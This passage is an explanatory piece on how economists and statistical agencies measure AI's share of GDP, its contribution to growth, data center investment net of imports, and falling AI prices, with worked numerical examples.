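The first step is to choose the relevant product categories, which requires a working definition of AI. The paper suggests four areas: chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and R&D. It leaves open whether to include data center construction.

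The second step is to estimate how much of each category is AI. This is the hard step, because every relevant category also contains other products. The paper reviews the data that might help, all of which has drawbacks.

| Area | Possible data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade statistics, company filings, private market research | Trade categories mix AI chips with others; filings may not separate American from foreign production |
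| Software and computer services | Company filings, private market research, pay by occupation | Data scientists and similar occupations also do work unrelated to AI |
| R&D | National Science Foundation surveys, federal budget documents | The surveys have not asked about AI consistently |
| Prices | Official price indexes, private price data | Official indexes do not track AI products separately |

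Occupational pay could at least set a ceiling. The paper suggests that AI's share of the software industry's output is probably no higher than the share of the industry's wages earned by data scientists, software testers and database architects. That was more plausible in January 2025, when the paper came out, than it is now, because an AI lab's sales per employee can be so high that its share of output far exceeds its share of wages.

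In the third step, statisticians use the tables to calculate AI's gross output, value added, employment and pay in each industry. To simplify this, BEA usually assumes that the selected products have the same cost structure as the rest of the industry. Suppose an industry has output of $200 billion and value added of $120 billion, and a quarter of its output is AI. The account then records $50 billion of AI output and $30 billion of AI value added. This assumption could be very inaccurate for a lab, because a typical software publisher does not spend half of its revenue on computing.

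A finished AI satellite account would use the same methods as GDP, so the two could be compared properly. But it would overlap with BEA's other satellite accounts. BEA estimated that the digital economy made up 10.0 percent of US GDP in 2022, for example. AI software would appear in both the digital economy account and the AI account, so adding their shares of GDP would count it twice.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a faster supplement, an index of AI use by industry and region. Statisticians could build it from the counts that AI providers already keep of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each customer uses. The index would show where use is growing months or years before a full account could, but it wouldn't measure output in dollars because token prices vary enormously between models. Brookings also suggests adding a separate category to the accounts themselves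 for AI services that businesses buy as inputs. This would supply the data that Carpinelli and colleagues lacked when they had to guess how AI sales divide between businesses and final buyers.

### Official work in 2026

By early December, BEA had apparently not released the experimental statistics that Arora promised for 2026. The planned statistics would include data center construction and energy use, which makes their boundary wider than the four areas in the 2025 working paper. In the four-company chain, adding the power company would raise the AI sector's value added from $115 to $120. Anyone who compares BEA's figure with Exponential View's will need to adjust for energy use and for investment in new data centers.

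Countries compile GDP under an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). Most still follow the 2008 edition, which does not mention AI explicitly. The 2025 edition introduces AI "as a distinct asset", according to the Cambridge economists Coyle and Poquiz, who add that AI investments, inputs and outputs remain difficult to value. Since software and R&D already count as investment, the change mostly gives a separate name to spending that GDP already includes. A country that adopts it could report AI investment, but its GDP would not rise by that amount.

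Britain has published a plan for its own account. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, identifies several product categories relevant to AI and explains the choice of each, but does not yet estimate AI's share of the economy. The problems it lists include residency and economic ownership, which matter more in Britain than in the United States. When a British company uses an American lab's model on a server in Ireland, very little of the production may be British, even if the benefits are.

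### The AI island

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates the sector's size from its electricity use because there are no official figures. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, although the paper is separate from that job. Korinek and McKelvey treat all the data centers and AI research labs in the United States as if they were on their own island. The island imports electricity, equipment and human labor from the mainland. It exports the answers its models produce and keeps the new models it trains as investment. Its GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of its final products minus its imports.

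This approach avoids most double counting because it measures computing only once, where it takes place. It starts with projections of how much electricity American AI data centers use. It then estimates chip hours from that electricity use, the mix of chips installed, and the power each type draws. Multiplying the chip hours by hourly rental prices gives the value of the computing, whether or not anyone rented it.

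Suppose, for example, that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A data center that uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours has supplied a million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that computing is worth $2 million. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the data center's electricity costs $112,000, or 5.6 percent of the value of the computing.

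Korinek and McKelvey estimate $219.17 billion of computing for the whole country in 2025. They had almost no data on how companies divide it between inference and training (which here includes all other research computing), so they assume an equal split. They value training at its rental value of $109.58 billion. Inference is worth more because customers also pay for the model and the software around it. They use data on AI companies' gross margins to set AI services revenue at 1.5 times the value of the inference computing, or $164.38 billion.

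They then subtract three imports. Data center staff cost $0.38 billion, an estimate based on the floor space that the equipment takes up. Electricity costs $11.90 billion at industrial prices. The engineers who build and run AI services cost $10.96 billion, which is simply 10 percent of the inference computing. Chips and buildings need no subtraction of their own. They are investment on the island but also imports, so they cancel out. The result, in billions of dollars, is:

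109.58 + 164.38 − 0.38 − 11.90 − 10.96 = 250.72

That is 0.76 percent of US GDP at its third-quarter 2026 level, and a slightly larger share of 2025 GDP, which was smaller. These figures are nominal. The paper also calculates real AI GDP, which grew far faster.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The equal split between training and inference is the assumption with the least evidence, but it affects the total much less than the rental price does. Computing moved from inference to training still counts at its full rental value, so only the markup and the 10 percent for engineers change. A change in the rental price affects nearly everything in the sum. The table recalculates AI GDP with one assumption changed at a time.

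| Assumption | AI GDP in 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| As published | 250.7 |
| Inference is 25% of computing | 228.8 |
| Inference is 75% of computing | 272.6 |
| Services revenue equals inference computing (no markup) | 195.9 |
| Services revenue is 2 times inference computing | 305.5 |
| Rental prices 20% lower | 198.1 |
| Rental prices 20% higher | 303.3 |

An error of 20 percent in rental prices is quite possible. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price available for each type of chip and hold it constant over time, but actual prices have varied widely. According to Business Engineer, the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip started at $3.05 an hour, fell to $1.70 in mid-2025 and later recovered to $2.40. If the paper's chip count means chips running all year, its totals for 2025 imply an average price of about $2.34 an hour for computing equivalent to one H100.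 That is within the range of market prices but well above that year's low.

The authors also made a second estimate from chip sales. It covers the whole world and shows spending up 166 percent in 2025, compared with 142 percent in the first estimate. They consider the two estimates consistent after adjusting for geography, and call this an informal validation. The comparison supports their estimate of the amount of computing more than its dollar value, because the number of chips sold is weak evidence of what an hour of chip time is worth.

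The island's estimate is harder to reconcile with Exponential View's. The island's AI services revenue was $164 billion in 2025 for the United States alone, while Exponential View found only $110 billion of generative AI revenue worldwide, even though its 12-month period ended later, after very rapid growth. Part of the gap comes from coverage, because the island includes answers that companies give away and computing they use internally, neither of which brings in direct revenue. The assumed share of inference could also be too high. Services revenue would equal $110 billion if inference used a third of computing instead of half. AI GDP would then fall only to about $236 billion, because the rest of the computing would count as investment in new models.

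AI GDP mainly measures how much computing takes place, valued at market rental prices. It is only 14 percent larger than the value of that computing, $219.17 billion, and the two grew at nearly the same rate in 2025. AI GDP would rise if companies ran their chips around the clock, even on models that nobody wanted.

### Is AI GDP value added?

AI GDP resembles value added, but the biggest conceptual difference is in how it treats labor. A company's ordinary value added includes its employees' pay, whereas AI GDP treats that pay as an import to the island and subtracts it. Adding back the two labor items raises the total to $262.1 billion. That total still omits researchers' pay, because Korinek and McKelvey value training by its computing alone. BEA would include that pay in the cost of own-account research, as in the estimate for Anthropic, so ordinary value added would be higher still.

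Other differences work in the opposite direction. The sum subtracts only one purchased input, electricity. Real data centers and labs also buy repairs, network connections, insurance, advertising and outside data, and ordinary value added would exclude all of these. Unsold inference is also treated differently. When a social media company uses its own chips to rank posts, national accountants normally record no separate sale, and the value of the ranking appears, if at all, in the company's advertising revenue. The island's accounts count the ranking as services revenue with a markup of 50 percent.

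AI GDP also should not be added to US GDP, because it consists mostly of production that US GDP already includes, along with some output that nobody pays for. Korinek and McKelvey write that most AI production is an intermediate good that "nets out" in the standard accounts, but that is true only of the expenditure side. The AI company's value added is still part of GDP, as in the example of the $25 code generator.

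Like GDP, the $250.72 billion does not subtract depreciation, so wear on the equipment is no reason to object to the label. But AI chips lose their value within a few years, and a large part of the total only pays for replacing them. An industry with longer-lasting equipment would have more income left after replacement from the same value added.

### Comparisons with software and airlines

A sector total is easier to interpret next to another industry's total, provided that both measure the same thing. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model producers account for a noticeable fraction of software industry gross output, and this comparison is consistent because both figures include duplicate sales. If Cursor collects $100 from customers and pays a lab $60, the software industry's gross output rises by $160, of which the lab's part is 38 percent. If the lab then pays $30 to a cloud provider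 in a different industry, the lab contributes $30 of the software industry's $70 in value added, or 43 percent. The two shares are close in this example but can differ more in other cases.

Converting the labs' share of software output into a share of GDP also requires knowing how much value they add per dollar of sales. Suppose the labs accounted for 10 percent of the software industry's gross output, and the industry's value added were 3 percent of GDP. The labs' share of GDP would be 0.3 percent only if they added as much value per dollar of sales as the average software company. They may well add less because of their computing bills, unless the value of their own research makes up the difference.

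Korinek and McKelvey compare AI GDP with the revenue of US passenger airlines, which they describe as similar in size. This mixes two measures, because airline revenue includes the cost of fuel, landing fees and maintenance, while AI GDP excludes electricity and even pay. The table compares the island's figures with those of a hypothetical airline industry that has $250 billion in revenue, spends $140 billion on purchased inputs and pays its staff $85 billion.

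| $ billion | AI island, 2025 | Hypothetical airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 274.0 | 250 |
| After purchased inputs | 262.1 | 110 |
| After purchased inputs and pay | 250.7 | 25 |

On the island's own terms, then, the comparison makes AI look too small. The last row is the equivalent of AI GDP, and airlines have little left at that point. The official release that the paper cites for airlines reports a net profit of only $1.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025. (Net profit is lower than the amount in the last row, because it also excludes depreciation, interest and tax.)

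By actual sales, however, the worldwide generative AI industry was smaller than the American airline industry. Airline revenue is money that customers paid, whereas much of the island's output is computing that nobody bought. The closest equivalent for AI is Exponential View's deduplicated revenue figure of $110 billion over 12 months. That is less than half of the airlines' revenue, and even the June 2026 run rate of $175 billion was smaller.

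## Data center investment, imports and the share of GDP growth credited to AI

Companies now spend far more on building data centers than customers pay for generative AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts US investment in data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. That is about 2.5 percent of US GDP and almost five times the generative AI industry's worldwide annualized revenue of $175 billion in June. The most dramatic claims about AI and the economy are based on this kind of spending, including the claim that it produced 92 percent of US growth in early 2025.

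### What $100 of investment adds to GDP

Take a company that spends $100 on a new data center. It pays $75 for servers from factories abroad and $25 to American builders and electricians. The expenditure approach to GDP records both the investment and the imports:

Addition to GDP = 100 − 75 = 25

The $100 of investment includes $75 of foreign production, and subtracting imports only removes that $75. If the company canceled the project, investment would fall by $100 and imports by $75, leaving GDP $25 lower. News reports often call imports a drag on growth, which wrongly suggests that the economy would have grown faster without the servers.

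AI hardware has a high import share. According to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026), the gross import share of high-tech equipment rose from about 70 percent before 2019 to almost 100 percent in 2025. The net share, which allows for American exports, rose from about 30 to 60 percent.

### Share of GDP, contribution to growth and effect on GDP

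Headlines confuse three quantities: AI investment as a share of GDP, its contribution to GDP growth, and how much lower GDP would be without the AI boom. The table shows all three for an imaginary country with no inflation, where imports make up 75 percent of AI investment. Without the boom, AI investment would have stayed at $150.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, $ | 10,000 | 10,200 | 10,400 |
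| AI investment, $ | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| AI investment as share of GDP | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Contribution to growth before subtracting imports, points | | 1.0 | 0 |
| Contribution to growth after subtracting imports, points | | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP lost without the boom | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In year 2, a journalist could write that AI investment is 2.9 percent of the economy, that it produced half of the year's 2 percent growth, or that GDP would be 0.4 percent lower without the boom. In year 3, AI investment contributes nothing to growth because it stays at the year 2 level. The last row assumes that nothing else would have changed without the boom, which is the assumption economists argue about most.

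The share of GDP is the easiest of the three to calculate, but the numerator needs checking. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the 2025 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, or 1.31 percent of US GDP. These companies also build data centers abroad, and not everything they buy is for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is for warehouses and deliveries.

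Spending totals that cover several years should be converted to annual averages before being compared with annual GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the data center buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That total is 31 percent of current annual GDP, but spending averages 3.63 percent of GDP a year over the eight years. Even that annual share is larger than the shares of GDP spent on the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms in their time.

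### The 92 percent claim

Investment in information processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth, according to a calculation Furman posted on X on September 27, 2025. Without that investment, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*).

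The percentage was so high partly because total growth was so low. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. Furman's 92 percent therefore represents a contribution of about 1.5 percentage points. The same 1.5 points would be 38 percent of growth in an economy growing by 4 percent, and 300 percent of growth in one growing by 0.5 percent. (A component can account for more than all of the growth if others shrank.)

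Furman's calculation covers all the software and computers that businesses buy, including ordinary office laptops, and leaves out data center buildings, even though the article's title refers to data centers. He did not subtract imports, and he warned against concluding that the economy would not have grown without the AI boom. With less investment in AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the loss.

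Carpinelli and colleagues redid the calculation in January 2026 with technology imports subtracted. This lowered the contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The table compares their results with the contribution of consumer spending.

| 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Technology investment after imports, points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
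| Consumer spending, points | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Technology investment as share of growth | −50% | 16% | 5% |

The −50 percent share is arithmetically correct but has no useful meaning, because the investment added to GDP while other components pulled it down. Carpinelli and colleagues put the investment's average contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed much more than either figure.

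Timing can also make quarterly figures like these misleading. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* that Goldman Sachs analysts thought companies had rushed to import equipment before tariffs rose. A server waiting in a warehouse counts as inventory, which cancels out the import in GDP. But a calculation that only compares technology investment with technology imports misses the inventory, so it understates the contribution when the server arrives and overstates it when the company installs the server.

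### Contributions to growth in 2026

Soto and colleagues published a method that other researchers can repeat with public data. They add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and related equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Apart from a small technical correction, the contribution of each category is:

Contribution to growth = share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth at an annual rate

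A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 40 percent therefore contributes 0.4 percentage points.

Some imported computers go to households, so they should not be subtracted from business investment. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply the trade adjustment by the share of capital goods in total trade in capital and consumer goods. If a country imported $150 of capital goods and $50 of consumer goods, they would count 75 percent of its computer imports. This correction is rough because the split for computers may differ a lot from the split for all goods.

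Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives results for two quarters. The early 2026 figure before subtracting imports can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Percentage points of GDP growth | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before net imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| After net imports | 0.14 | 0.73 |

GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so the contribution after imports was 35 percent of growth. That contribution was five times as large as in the previous quarter, mostly because investment grew faster and partly because imports subtracted less. A headline based on one quarter could easily misrepresent the trend.

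Not all of the 0.73 points are due to AI. They include all growth in business software, much of which would have happened without AI, and some power equipment for factories and homes. But the method leaves out communications equipment, which data centers need in large quantities. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that economists have not agreed on how to identify AI investment in official statistics.

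AI investment's contribution to GDP growth, after subtracting imports, may have been close to zero by the third quarter of 2026. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. The investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted. This calculation probably understates AI's contribution, because it omits data center and power station construction, which has the highest domestic content, and subtracts all imported semiconductors, including those for cars and phones.

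Higher estimates are still being published. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reported an estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. His 1.3 points is close to the 1.18 points in the table above, which suggests that he may not have subtracted imports.

### Furman's simulation

Contributions to growth are an accounting measure, so they can't show what would have happened without the boom. In November 2026, Furman tried to estimate that with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

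Furman explains in *What If?* that an adjustment to every equation in each quarter first makes the model's results match the data exactly. The simulation then changes only data center investment and solves the model again with the same adjustments. The difference between the two sets of results is the estimated effect of the boom.

Furman counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, since companies would have bought computers without generative AI. This additional spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the total of 2.5 percent. (It has nothing to do with the five technology companies' 1.31 percent, which is all of their capital expenditure in 2025.)

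Furman assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall. The domestic part of the additional spending is then:

1.3% of GDP × (1 − 0.75) = 0.325% of GDP

That is about $107 billion a year out of $429 billion. Builders and suppliers spend some of this income, which raises GDP further. But in the model, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates in response to the stronger economy, which reduces housing construction and other investment. These effects roughly cancel out, leaving GDP about 0.3 percent higher and the unemployment rate about 0.1 percentage points lower than without the boom.

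With the same additional spending, the domestic part would be 0.52 percent of GDP at an import share of 60 percent and 0.13 percent at a share of 90 percent. Furman thinks the true import share could be higher than 75 percent.

The boom in AI stocks has an effect on GDP similar to that of the data centers. Since ChatGPT came out, seven companies have produced roughly 40 percent of the American stock market's gain, and households spend part of what they gain. Adding the stock market to the simulation raises the total effect to 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion a year. Unemployment is then 0.3 percentage points lower and the Federal Reserve's main interest rate about 0.35 percentage points higher. If a shareholder spends gains from AI stocks on a new kitchen, the AI boom led to the purchase, but AI did not produce the kitchen.

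Furman also simulated future scenarios. If additional investment levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, the rate it should reach by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP grows to 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If it keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect reaches 0.7 percent. If the data center boom ends and AI stocks lose their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would not be a recession, and University of Hawaiʻi economists agree in UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026).

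These results come from a model that tends to produce small effects. Furman warns that it represents supply chains and financial markets poorly, and that much of it is based on data from calmer periods. A stock market crash that damaged banks or other lenders could do more harm than the simulation suggests. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, which Carollo and colleagues find has been small so far.

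Simpler comparisons with past trends give results of a similar size. Klein (2025), in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, estimates that GDP was 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend. S&P economists Panday and Gruenwald estimate about 0.5 percent for the same quarter, but they also include power construction, software and R&D.

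### How the estimates fit together

Goldman Sachs usually publishes two estimates of AI's contribution to growth, because it thinks official statistics miss part of the investment in chips. In September 2025 it estimated that AI had added 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth since 2022, and 0.3 points to what it called "true GDP". In November 2026 it forecast that AI investment would add 0.6 points to growth in 2027, or 0.2 points without semiconductors, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

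| Source | Period | What the estimate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, on Furman's 2025 post | First half of 2025 | Share of growth, before imports | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Share of growth, after imports | About 20% |
| Lichtenberg, on Goldman Sachs | 2022 to 2025 | Contribution to growth per year | 0.1 points measured, 0.3 corrected |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Contribution to growth, after imports | 0.73 points |
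| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Contribution to growth, after imports | About zero |
| Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | Effect on the level of GDP | 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market |
| Reuters, on Goldman Sachs | 2027 (forecast) | Contribution to growth | 0.2 points, or 0.6 with semiconductors |

The 0.73 points from Soto and colleagues is an annual rate for a single quarter, so it is not directly comparable with Furman's 0.3 percent, which is the effect of more than two years of additional investment. The addition to GDP in those three months was a quarter of the annual rate, about 0.18 percent. Including the previous quarter, when the contribution was 0.14 points at an annual rate, gives about 0.22 percent over six months. The remaining difference is not surprising, because Soto and colleagues count all the growth in their categories, while Furman counts only spending above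 trend.

Goldman Sachs expects annualized spending to rise from more than $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027, when it would equal nearly 4 percent of GDP. An increase of up to $500 billion is about 1.5 percent of GDP, yet it adds only 0.2 points to growth excluding semiconductors. Imports explain most of the gap, and averaging over the year explains some of it. Prices also affect the comparison, because spending is nominal and contributions to growth are real. If memory chips become more expensive, companies spend more on the same servers, and real investment stays the same. Better chips raise real investment relative to spending. Epoch AI, which tracks data center spending as a share of GDP, notes that real investment in computers has grown faster than nominal investment because quality has improved.

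### Chips designed in America and made abroad

Subtracting imports can take away too much. Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI have each identified a different reason why measured GDP may be too low.

Goldman Sachs objects to how the statistics treat chips imported separately from servers. As *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* explains, BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which count toward final demand only when someone sells the product that contains them. That works for a chip in a laptop. But if a data center operator imports $50 of chips and installs them in its own servers, the $50 of investment and the $50 of imports should cancel out in GDP. If the statistics show the import without the investment, GDP is $50 too low. Goldman Sachs estimated the total missing at about $115 billion in 2025.

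Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) is about the profit Nvidia makes on its chip designs. Nvidia, based in California, pays contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, then sells many of them to server makers outside the United States. American data center owners import the finished servers. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000 to a server maker, which charges the data center owner $50,000 for it.

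| $ per chip | With the design recorded as an export | As recorded now |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center owner | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports | 30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Addition to US GDP | 30,000 | 0 |

The import figure is correct, because the American buyer pays the foreign server maker $50,000. The missing entry is an export of $30,000. Using imports to measure foreign production would still overstate it, because imports in the example equal 100 percent of the investment, but foreign companies produced only 40 percent of its value.

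The export goes unrecorded because the chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them. When Nvidia sells a chip in Taiwan to a server maker in Mexico, American customs officials have nothing to record. There is also no export of intellectual property to count, because TSMC doesn't pay a license fee for the design. By contrast, when Apple imports an iPhone and sells it to an American customer, its markup comes after the import and is counted in GDP.

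Under international guidelines, statisticians should already record sales like Nvidia's as exports. BEA considered the change in 2014 but did not adopt it, partly because it lacked data and partly because critics objected to counting goods from foreign factories as American exports. Taiwan follows the guidelines, so it does not count Nvidia's profit either, and the profit is missing from world GDP.

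Nvidia's profit does appear in gross domestic income (GDI), the total that statisticians get from the income approach. But GDI has its own errors, for example because people hide income from the tax authorities. In the first quarter of 2026, GDI was 0.9 percent lower than GDP, even though it included Nvidia's profit. Switching to GDI would therefore not produce a more reliable total.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's American operating profit to estimate the amount missing from GDP, and concludes that measured US GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. Profit is a sensible choice because GDP already includes the pay of Nvidia's designers as a cost of own-account research. The estimate may be slightly too high, since the statistics do capture some of Nvidia's chip sales.

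Epoch AI also projects that the error could reach almost two percentage points of annual growth by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profit keeps growing exponentially. An error that large would require Nvidia's annual profit to be rising by more than $600 billion a year. Nvidia's market value of $3.6 trillion in November 2026 suggests that investors don't expect profit to grow that fast.

The error in the current figures is still large compared with the other estimates. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, or 0.36 percent of GDP. Adding all of it to Furman's 0.3 percent would more than double the estimated effect of the data center boom, but would overstate it, because Nvidia was already profitable before mid-2024 and also supplies data centers abroad. The effect on unemployment would hardly change, because Nvidia doesn't need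 more designers to sell more copies of the same chip.

Suppose a $100 data center includes $75 of imports, and a third of that $75 is profit on American designs. The project then adds $50 to true GDP, twice the measured $25.

### From building data centers to selling computing

All of these figures measure spending on AI, not output by AI. Builders, electricians and chip companies produce a new data center, and its cost may enter GDP before it starts running and producing AI output.

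Carpinelli and colleagues estimate how large that output could be. The server rack they consider costs $4.5 million to deploy and rents for at least $6.6 million a year, while electricity, maintenance and other operating costs are only $190,000. At that rent, the owner would recover the cost in about eight months. Their final estimate is a payback period of around a year, with a considerable margin for error.

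If data centers are full and earn back their cost in about a year, new ones bring in roughly as much revenue each year as was invested in them. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does.

The rental prices are the ones cloud companies advertised in October 2025, and large customers usually pay less. If the owner received half the advertised price and rented out the rack 80 percent of the time, yearly revenue would be about $2.6 million and the payback period almost two years. The estimate also depends on the doubtful assumption that final users buy most of the computing.

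Customers worldwide paid $110 billion for generative AI in the 12 months to mid-2026, about a quarter of what the five large technology companies invested in 2025 alone. Many data centers train new models, rank social media posts or run conventional software, so this comparison is too harsh. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $219 billion for the rental value of American AI computing in 2025 is closer to what Carpinelli and colleagues meant to measure. The Carpinelli estimate therefore looks reasonable for the value of the computing but too optimistic about what final customers would pay for it.

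The national accounts by industry contain some early evidence of output as well as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues add up the value added of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. Together these industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the second, about 40 percent of growth in the half year. That is more than technology investment contributed after subtracting imports, but these industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

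The output of data centers has a much higher domestic share than the investment that built them. An imported rack adds almost nothing to US GDP when it arrives, but nearly all of the rent it earns in Ohio counts as American value added. But GDP does not subtract depreciation. If a $4.5 million rack lasts four years, its owner must spend more than $1.1 million a year, mostly abroad, to replace it.

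Investment and output can also move in opposite directions. If companies stopped expanding their data centers in 2028 and bought only replacement equipment, AI investment would fall. This fall would reduce GDP growth, perhaps by as much as AI investment raises it now. The existing data centers would keep running, and AI output could be higher than ever.

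## Falling prices and the growth of real AI output

Because prices are falling, the AI industry's sales can grow much more slowly than the amount of AI it supplies. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which measures the value of the work done by American data centers and labs, rose from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025 in nominal terms, a factor of about 2.4. In real terms it rose by a factor of almost 28. The difference comes entirely from the deflator, the price index used to adjust for falling prices.

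### From spending to real output

With growth expressed as a multiple, a deflator works by simple division:

Growth in real output = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

If spending doubles and the price halves, real output quadruples. Most prices change by a few percent a year, so a poor deflator causes a small error for most goods. But estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 7 percent to well over 90 percent. When spending rises 2.4 times, a 7 percent fall in price makes real output 2.6 times as large, and a 94 percent fall makes it 39 times as large.

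The estimates differ so much because AI models keep improving, and statisticians have to decide how much of the improvement to treat as a lower price. Suppose a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the company replaces the model behind it with one that can do twice as much. A matched-model index compares the price of each product with its own price a month earlier, so it shows no change. A hedonic index estimates how prices depend on quality and calculates the price change at constant quality, so it could show that the price had halved.

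The US consumer price index adjusts computer prices for improvements in quality. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, notes that the index's price for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although the price shoppers paid for a new computer did not fall that much. The index does not adjust software prices in this way. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks matched models of software instead. For AI that companies build for themselves, statistical agencies often use generic software deflators, according to Brookings. Official real output therefore includes little of the improvement in AI.

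### A deflator for inference and one for training

Korinek and McKelvey built their own deflators. For inference, they used OpenRouter prices from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The data group models into tiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Each month, the index compares the lowest price in each tier with the lowest price a month earlier. It then averages these changes across tiers and links the monthly averages into a series.

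By this estimate, the price of a token at constant performance falls 97 percent a year, so the same money buys 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But newer models also write longer answers, with length growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that the same money buys about 16 times as many answers, so the price of an answer falls 94 percent a year.

Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $35. The answer costs 3.5 cents. A year later a million tokens cost $1 and the answer takes 2,200 tokens, so it costs 0.22 cents, about a sixteenth as much. Spending on inference rose about 2.4 times in 2025, and multiplying that by the fall in the cost of an answer gives growth in real output of about 39 times.

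For training, the paper relies on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Physical computing capacity grew 3.1 times in 2025, and better algorithms made each unit as productive as about 2.8 units the year before. Multiplying the two gives growth in real training output of about 8.9 times. Since spending rose only 2.4 times, the implied price of training fell by 73 percent.

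With inference and training weighted equally, real AI production grew 23.7-fold, an increase of 2,271 percent. Real AI GDP grew even faster, because the electricity and labor that the calculation subtracts grew more slowly than output.

### Why $31.2 trillion is not the size of the AI economy

Korinek and McKelvey's index of real AI GDP, set at 100 in 2023, reaches 2,700 in 2024 and 74,445 in 2025. Nominal AI GDP was $41.9 billion in 2023. Multiplying that by 744 gives $31.2 trillion for 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is close to the GDP of the United States.

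In 2025 dollars, the same index puts AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025, its nominal value, and at only $337 million in 2023. The choice of base year doesn't affect growth, but it determines whether AI appears to be as large as the American economy in 2025 or to have barely existed in 2023.

A two-good economy shows the source of the problem. In year 1, people spend 1 on AI and 99 on everything else. In year 2, the quantity of AI is 27 times as large and its price is one eleventh as high. Everything else grows by 2 percent at constant prices.

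| | AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 quantities at year 1 prices | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Year 2 quantities at year 1 prices | 27 | 100.98 | 127.98 |
| Year 1 quantities at year 2 prices | 0.09 | 99 | 99.09 |
| Year 2 quantities at year 2 prices | 2.45 | 100.98 | 103.43 |

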